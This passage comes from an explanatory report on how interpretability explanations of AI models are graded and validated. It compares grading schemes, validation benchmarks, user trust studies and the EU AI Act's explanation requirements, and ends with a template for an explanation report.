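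The tiers need validation as much as the letters do. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* also has numerical cut-offs, including 0.7 for measurement reliability, but the site has no data on whether Tier 3 claims are right more often than Tier 2 claims.

### GRADE in medicine

*Verdicts* names GRADE as one of its models. Doctors and guideline panels use this system, which dates from 2004, to rate the evidence behind a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies starts at "low". Raters then lower the grade if, for instance, the studies contradict one another, cover different patients from those the guideline is for, or are too small to give a precise estimate. They also lower it if unfavourable studies probably went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large.

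The most useful feature to copy is the stated reason for every change in grade. A reader can check the reason in "Low, because the studies disagree", which a bare score such as 0.41 leaves out. Several of the reasons also apply directly to explanations of AI models. The evidence for an explanation is inconsistent if the explanation changes with the random seed, and indirect if the explanation was tested on template sentences but is used for real loan applications.

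Critics of GRADE object that trained raters can reach different grades from the same studies, and that its starting points undervalue good observational research. They also question whether a higher grade reliably predicts that later studies will confirm the result. The same demand for evidence applies to a cut-off at 0.80. In medicine, researchers can compare old grades with the results of later, larger trials, but for most circuits in language models there is no later study that establishes the right answer.

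The framework is also modeled partly on Hill's nine considerations from 1965 for judging cause and effect in epidemiology. *Verdicts* acknowledges that Hill didn't intend them as a checklist, but the tiers turn them into one. This makes grading more predictable but leaves less room for unusual cases such as redundant parts.

### Grading by agreement

Disagreement between raters can itself become the basis of a grade. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale proposes a rule that doesn't require anyone to decide which analysis is correct. The analyst lists every defensible combination of settings, runs them all and uses fixed code to turn each circuit into a standard statement. The most common statement passes if:

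share of combinations that produce it ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations must agree. For the Mary and John task, 41.1% of the combinations produced the most common statement, that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers.

Fixing some choices in advance reduced disagreement, but not enough. When every analyst used the same evaluation metric, the most influential choice, two statements still differed 59.4% of the time. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of equal size, they differed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of equal size differed 38.2% of the time, so the analysis does find something real.

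The share depends on how detailed the statement is. A version for people affected by a decision had only two possible forms, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%. The share also depends on the mix of settings. More than half of the combinations of settings produced no circuit that met the required score. This happened with 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency as the metric and 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining results instead of the planned 25%.

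Passing would show only that the conclusion doesn't depend on who did the analysis. If every method shares a flaw, all the analysts can agree on the same wrong statement. Agreement is therefore a reasonable requirement for a high grade, but it isn't enough on its own.

### Testing grades on networks with known mechanisms

Finding out how often an A is right requires networks whose mechanism is known in advance, such as those compiled with Tracr. InterpBench provides small transformers that its creators trained to follow a known circuit, which gives them more natural weights than compiled networks have. To validate a scale, a tester would:

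1. Fix the scale, the ablation method and the definition of a correct explanation.
2. Collect right and wrong explanations of many such networks, including wrong ones that are nearly right.
3. Have graders who don't know the answers grade them all.
4. Calculate the share of correct explanations for each grade.

The first step is harder than it sounds, even when the mechanism is known. *WOMBAT* (2026) builds networks that output 1 exactly when a molecule contains a certain pattern of atoms. Its answer key includes every atom in every occurrence of the pattern. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, an explanation that highlights one occurrence is enough to account for the output but misses about half of the key. Whether to mark that explanation correct depends on the claim being graded. Similarly, the correct circuit for the Tracr network that outputs the proportion of "x" changes with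 the ablation method.

Shi and colleagues found that both of their hard-coded circuits passed their tests for an ideal circuit. This is encouraging, but two passes out of two are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 16%. And because both circuits were correct, the result doesn't show that the tests reject wrong ones.

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, compares methods on four tasks. Two of them, the Mary and John task and arithmetic, were already well studied, and the other two use multiple-choice questions that researchers had not studied in this way. *MIB* found clear differences between methods, which help researchers choose one. But an ordinary trained model has no answer key, so a higher score doesn't establish how often a method's explanations are right.

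A more recent comparison shows that a score can be a poor guide to the answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran several circuit-finding methods on the Mary and John task and compared the results with the heads that earlier research had identified. Three of the methods are variants of edge attribution patching, which quickly estimates how much each connection matters. The last column applies Glassbox's cut-offs for sufficiency to the score of the circuit alone.

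| Method | Recovery when the circuit's activity is restored | Score of the circuit alone, with the rest set to zero | Known heads found | Grade for sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version (EAP) | 1.00 | 0.883 | 60% | A |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.698 | 60% | B |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.217 | 67% | D |

The circuit with the lowest grade contains the largest share of the known heads. The difference is small, and the known heads come from earlier analysis rather than from a purpose-built network, so this doesn't prove that the grades rank circuits in the wrong order. But all three circuits get a perfect score on the restoration test, and neither that score nor the grade would help a grader pick the circuit closest to the published one. *CircuitKIT* concludes that developers should report several measures instead of a single number.

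### When 27 out of 30 are right

Suppose a tester carries out the four steps and finds that 27 of 30 A-graded explanations are correct. That is 90%, but 30 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, takes this into account. With p = 0.9, n = 30 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

- centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.855
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.111
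- interval = 0.855 ± 0.111, or about 74% to 97%

An A could therefore mean that one explanation in four is wrong. If the 30 explanations come from only a few networks, the true uncertainty is larger, because explanations of the same network tend to succeed or fail together.

The figure for A-grades also doesn't justify separating A from B. Suppose 21 of 30 B-graded explanations are correct. That is 20 percentage points below the A-grade figure, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 39 points. The tester would need more explanations before claiming that A-graded ones are correct more often than B-graded ones.

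Even a precise figure applies only to networks like those tested. The share of right answers among the A-grades depends partly on how many right explanations went in. Suppose the tester began with 30 right explanations and 30 wrong ones, and the scale gave an A to 27 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. On a large language model, right explanations may be much rarer:

| | Right explanations | Wrong explanations | A-grades that are right |
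|---|---|---|---|
| Test networks | 27 of 30 get an A | 3 of 30 get an A | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Language model | 27 of 30 get an A | 27 of 270 get an A | 27 of 54 (50%) |

The scale's error rate is the same in both rows, but an A is far less trustworthy in the second. In practice the error rate would probably rise too, because compiled networks have few backup parts and language models have many. Neither Glassbox nor Mechanistic Validity appears to report even the figures in the first row.

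### The Mary and John explanation under both schemes

| Explanation | Glassbox scale | Mechanistic Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Mahale's six heads | D on F1 (A, C and D on the three columns) | Tier 1, proposed |
| 26 heads | C as published, D by the printed F1, C by the recalculated one | Tier 2, causally suggestive |

(The 26 heads in the second column are those of Glassbox's benchmark, and the documentation doesn't list them all. The tier is for Wang and colleagues' circuit.)

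The D means that the six heads fall below a threshold nobody has validated. The explanation isn't necessarily wrong, and six random heads also get a D. The tier comes with a more informative reason. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* requires that ablating the cited parts do more damage than ablating random ones, but ablating Mahale's six heads did less (22.0% against 28.8%). So the explanation is clear enough to test but has not passed that test.

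For the 26 heads, the C is too sensitive to the calculation to support any conclusion. A reader can conclude from Tier 2 that the circuit takes part in choosing the name. Shi and colleagues independently support this with their finding that removing the circuit does more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. Tier 2 does not establish that the circuit serves only this task or that no other account fits. The circuit's sufficiency also falls from 87% to below 50% with some other ablation methods, so any claim that the heads are enough must name the method.

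*Verdicts* recommends that graders publish a short statement along with the tier. For the six heads, it could be:

- **Verdict:** proposed.
- **Strongest evidence:** restoring L9H9 alone moves the logit difference 17.4% of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one.
- **Weakest evidence:** ablating six random heads does more damage than ablating the six cited ones.
- **Next experiment:** run the six heads with everything else ablated, then ablate them together with the remaining backup name movers and compare both results with random heads.
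- **Scope:** GPT-2 Small, two sentence templates and 25 pairs of names.

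## Writing and reading an explanation report

A statement like the one for Mahale's six heads helps only if readers understand it as the grader meant it, and experiments suggest that many won't.

### How readers react to a score

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) came close to testing a trust grade in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors a series of images, each with a heat map of the regions that had supposedly driven a model's classification and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2. The faithfulness score is the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. The paper calls it an F-score, but it is unrelated to F1.

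The researchers invented the models and explanations, so they could combine very high scores (such as 0.95) and very low ones (such as 0.05) with heat maps that highlighted either the right region or an irrelevant one. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays, which doctors can do and students can't. Another was to tell male butterflies from female ones, which the researchers taught only the students to do.

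The table shows how far each change moved the average rating. The largest possible move is 4 points.

| Readers | Right heat map instead of wrong: score high / score low | High score instead of low: heat map right / heat map wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors on butterflies (untaught) | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |
| Students on butterflies (taught) | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Students on X-rays (untaught) | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
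| Doctors on X-rays (trained) | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |

The most worrying figure is the 1.11 for doctors. A score of 0.05 means that the heat map barely describes the model, so it hardly matters whether the map highlights the right part of the lung. The doctors still trusted the model much more when it did. One wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats". The doctors responded to plausibility even when they could see from the score that faithfulness was almost nil.

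Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the four effects of the score on laypeople was statistically significant (the 0.80), and on X-rays the students barely reacted to it. (The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 ÷ 36 tests is 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.) The students' written comments do support the conclusion. One student used the score for the lungs because they couldn't judge the highlighted region.

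Participants rated the model, not the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they understood what the score applied to. A low score is a reason to ignore the heat map, but not in itself a reason to reject a model that is right 97% of the time.

### Over-reliance, and explanations that helped

Specialists misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that participants over-trusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

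An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They built explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but cited correlated features instead of race and gender. Readers with legal knowledge were more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations. The same problem arose with the postcode and the applicant's age, but here the researchers chose the more acceptable of two explanations on purpose.

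A language model's explanation is usually fluent text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or the explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's own confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. This result supports putting confidence labels on answers, but the study didn't test labels on explanations.

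Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and people could check the answer more easily by following the explanation than by solving the maze. Readers can easily check an explanation such as "a higher income would have changed the decision" if they can change the income and run the model again, but most have no easy way to check a list of attention heads.

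None of these experiments used letter grades, and nobody appears to have published a test of letter grades on explanations of AI models. An experimenter could run one cheaply by showing readers right and wrong explanations with an accurate grade, a misleading grade or no grade, and counting how often they acted on the wrong ones.

### How a report can look more complete than it is

Glassbox is a good case for studying presentation because Mahale discloses enough for readers to compare the advertising with the details. The sample card on the website shows a grade of A and an F1 of 0.89 for a sentence that has an F1 of 0.49 in the documentation. The card's circuit also has 12 heads, while the benchmark's has 26.

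Further down, the Glassbox website shows a sample audit of another text, "The European AI Act requires...", with the same grade and the same F1 of 0.89. The figure is probably a placeholder, although the page doesn't label it as one and two unrelated texts could have the same score by coincidence.

The sample audit also draws conclusions about a whole system from one prompt. It lists GPT-2 Small under "Financial Services" and classes it as high-risk, although the prompt has nothing to do with finance. Every section of the document is ticked, including those on bias testing and the origin of the training data, but the example command supplies only the model, the prompt, the expected next word and two labels. Analyzing attention heads on one prompt cannot establish where a model's training data came from.

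Percentages without a denominator are harder to notice. An example in Glassbox's documentation prints a pass rate of 0.875 and the overall status "COMPLIANT", but not the number of checks. If there were eight, one failed, and a reader would want to know which, because the rate would be 0.875 whether the failure was in a spelling check or a bias test.

The card leaves out the most informative part of the documentation's result for the Mary and John sentence: the label "backup_mechanisms" and the two scores behind the F1. An informed reader would understand from the label that other parts of the model can take over from the cited ones. One of the scores, a comprehensiveness of 0.37, means that 63% of the logit difference remained after the ablation.

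Precise numbers in fluent sentences are persuasive for much the same reason that long explanations are. One Glassbox component turns results into plain English for compliance officers. Its sample headline is "Circuit Grade: Good (F1 = 0.73) — Meets Article 15(1) accuracy threshold". The F1 score describes the explanation, not the model's accuracy, and Article 15(1) contains no threshold. Another example has John give Mary a gift instead of a drink, but reports the same three scores to a tenth of a percentage point. It also gives L9H6 a score of 0.1231, while Mahale's paper attributes 12.3% of the effect to L8H10. These numbers may have been meant only as illustrations, but a reader has no way to tell.

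The word "Compliant" is the most misleading, because it states a legal conclusion that the test did not assess. Glassbox's documentation is also inconsistent about the word. It is the overall status in the example with the 0.875 pass rate, but the toolkit's JavaScript interface has only the statuses "conditionally compliant", "incomplete" and "non-compliant".

The disclaimers in the documentation are good. Mahale writes that the outputs are "a starting point for this documentation, not a finished regulatory submission". Responsible people in the organisation must review, complete and sign them. But the advice on the Glassbox website is to "Submit directly to auditors or notified bodies" (notified bodies are organisations that check certain systems before sale). The card could carry a disclaimer too: "The F1 score is 0.49, measured on one sentence. The cut-offs have not been validated. This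 is not a legal assessment."

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission publishes the amended text article by article, including *Article 11*, *Article 13*, *Article 15*, *Article 86* and *Annex IV*. In the Act, a "provider" is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it.

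| Provision | What it requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Article 11 | Providers write technical documentation before they sell the system and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. |
| Annex IV | The documentation covers nine points, including the system's design, the tests and metrics, and why the performance metrics suit this system. |
| Article 13 | Deployers can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions describe, "where applicable", what the system offers to help explain its output. |
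| Article 15 | The system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions state the accuracy metrics. |
| Article 86 | Deployers give people affected by certain decisions "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

None of these provisions sets a threshold for the faithfulness of an explanation or mentions F1, circuits or ablation. Article 15 doesn't give a number for accuracy either. Its second paragraph, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces, leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Glassbox's documentation describes a cut-off of 0.65 as derived from Article 15(1), but that paragraph contains nothing to derive it from. Glassbox's website also lists a mathematical "explainability proof" under Article 52, which concerns general-purpose models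 with systemic risk and doesn't require such a proof.

Even without a threshold, a provider who advertises an explanation feature that routinely gives the wrong reasons would have trouble meeting Article 13, which requires the information in the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A provider who relies on F1 as a performance metric should also expect to justify it under point 4 of Annex IV, and an A grade from the tool would be a poor justification.

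The Glassbox templates omit point 4 of the Annex, the explanation of why the metrics are suitable. The template on the website has eight sections, while the Annex has nine points. The template in the documentation has nine sections, but its fourth contains the circuit, the F1 and the grade instead of that explanation. Neither template has a section for point 7, the technical standards that the provider applied.

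Article 86 matters most to the loan applicant. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the "or" rule, the explanation "your income was too low" is clear, and most people would find it meaningful. But it leaves out the postcode list, which an applicant could reasonably argue is one of the "main elements" of the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful". In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful and that people can act on them.

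### The dates now in force

Glassbox's website and documentation both give an outdated deadline of August 2026 for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change in the package.

| Date | What applies |
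|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11, 13 and 15 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems that are already on the market when the obligations begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

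Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't postpone it. According to the European Commission (2026), most of the Act's rules started to apply on 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, these include the right to an explanation in Article 86. Its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed.

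The European Union attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Any future numerical requirement for explanations is more likely to appear in a standard than in the Act. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order the operators it supervises to explain their systems. The Office can fine them for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that answers with an unexplained "Grade A" therefore takes a risk it could avoid by describing its tests plainly.

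### What experts and NIST add

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and AI about explainability under the Act. They contacted 50 people. The eight who took part all worked in Europe and had at least five years' experience. The interviews ran from December 2024 to March 2025, before the Omnibus.

The experts complained that the Act doesn't define what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations that satisfy the wording of the law without helping anyone. One said that tools like SHAP are too technical for most users, and others said that many companies lack staff who can apply such tools correctly. They wanted clearer standards, rules for particular sectors, and "sandboxes" where companies can test ways of complying under supervision.

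Eight volunteers are too few to show how common superficial compliance is, and they were predicting it more than reporting it. But their prediction fits the sample card well, since a letter grade with a tick beside it is an attractive product when the law's requirements are vague.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a more useful vocabulary. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose that a system should:

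- provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
- make them understandable to the people they are for (meaningful);
- reflect correctly why it produced the output or how it works (explanation accuracy);
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

NIST's "meaningful" principle is close to plausibility, and its "explanation accuracy" principle is close to faithfulness. NIST distinguishes explanation accuracy from the accuracy of the system's decisions, a distinction missing from the phrase "Meets Article 15(1) accuracy threshold". The principles are voluntary and have no pass marks, so a vendor that turns them into a grade must choose the cut-offs itself. No principle is devoted to completeness, so a report that follows all four still needs a place to list omissions.

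### A one-page report

The template below puts the claim and its limits before the scores, because readers who have already seen a convincing picture may discount a later warning. This order is a guess based on the doctors' behaviour, and nobody has tested it on a report like this.

The example covers the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, with later tests by Miller and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues.

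| Heading | What to write | The Mary and John example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Two or three sentences for someone who will read nothing else | We know some of the parts that GPT-2 Small uses to choose "Mary" over "John". We don't know all of them. This is not an assessment of the model's accuracy or safety. |
| Claim | One testable statement per line | (1) The 26 listed heads take part in the choice. (2) With the other heads held at average values, they come close to reproducing it. |
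| Scope | Model version, inputs, and whether the claim covers each case or an average | GPT-2 Small; 15 sentence templates; averages only. Not covered: sentences that repeat both names, or why the model expects a name at all. |
| Method | What was changed, what replaced it, and both numbers behind any percentage | Other heads set to their averages over sentences with unrelated names. Logit difference: 3.10 for the circuit, 3.56 for the model (87%). |
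| Controls | The score of random parts, and effects on other tasks | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. Effects on other tasks: not tested. |
| Omissions | What stayed on, what nobody examined, and failed searches | The MLP blocks stayed on, and the model can't do the task without them. Removing certain combinations of heads left a gap of up to 87% between circuit and model. |
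| Stability | Results with other data and settings, and the spread between cases | Other kinds of ablation gave scores from below 0% to above 100%. The middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 points. |
| Verdict | One for each claim | (1) Supported. (2) Supported only for the ablation described. |
| What would change it | A result that would raise the verdict and one that would lower it | Raise (2): a similar score on new templates with two other replacement values. Lower (1): random circuits do as much damage in a repeat test. |

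The verdict row could include a letter grade, but only with the name of the scale and the rule that produced the grade. The page should also include a date, the name of whoever ran the tests and a link to the code. If the developer updates the model, the verdict is no longer valid until someone repeats the tests.

A report can enter "Not tested" in a row but should not leave the row empty, because a reader will assume there was nothing to report. The template also makes a weak result harder to hide. For Mahale's six heads, the control row would have to show that removing random heads did more damage than removing those six.

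A person affected by a decision needs a much shorter text that includes something they can check. For the applicant who failed both checks under the "or" rule, it could be: "The system refused your application because your income was below the limit and your postcode was on a list. Either reason alone was enough. We ran your application again with a higher income, and the system still refused it." If a lender doesn't want to send that letter, that would be a good reason to review the postcode list.

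### Questions to put to any graded report

1. What received the grade? It could be the model, its answer or the explanation. If the report is unclear, treat the grade as applying only to the explanation.
2. Which words in the explanation did the test check? "L9H9 affects the answer" and "L9H9 identifies the recipient" can appear beside the same score, though only the first follows from an ablation.
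3. How many cases were there, and who chose them? Ask for the worst case as well as the average. If the grade is for one decision, ask whether the tester ran that decision.
4. What is each percentage a percentage of? Mahale's six heads account for 61.4% or 100% depending on the answer.
5. What did random parts score? A reader with time for only one question should pick this one. It takes the analyst little effort to answer, and a score that random parts can match means very little.
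6. What did the analyst leave switched on or never look at? "Nothing" is almost never true for a language model.
7. Did the analyst choose the settings and cut-offs before seeing the results? If not, ask how many combinations they tried.
8. Which other explanation would have passed the same test? For unit 12 in the loan model, the answer is "it reads the applicant's age", and a regulator needs to hear it.
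9. How often do explanations with this grade turn out to be right? For the scales in use now, the honest answer is that nobody knows. A vendor who gives a figure should be able to name the networks it comes from.
10. Does the report make a legal claim? If it does, ask which provision contains the requirement, and read the provision. Article 15 takes a few minutes.
11. Can someone else get the same number? Glassbox's documentation gives a running time of 1.8 seconds for GPT-2 Small on a laptop, so anyone who doubts the 0.89 on the card can run the sentence themselves.
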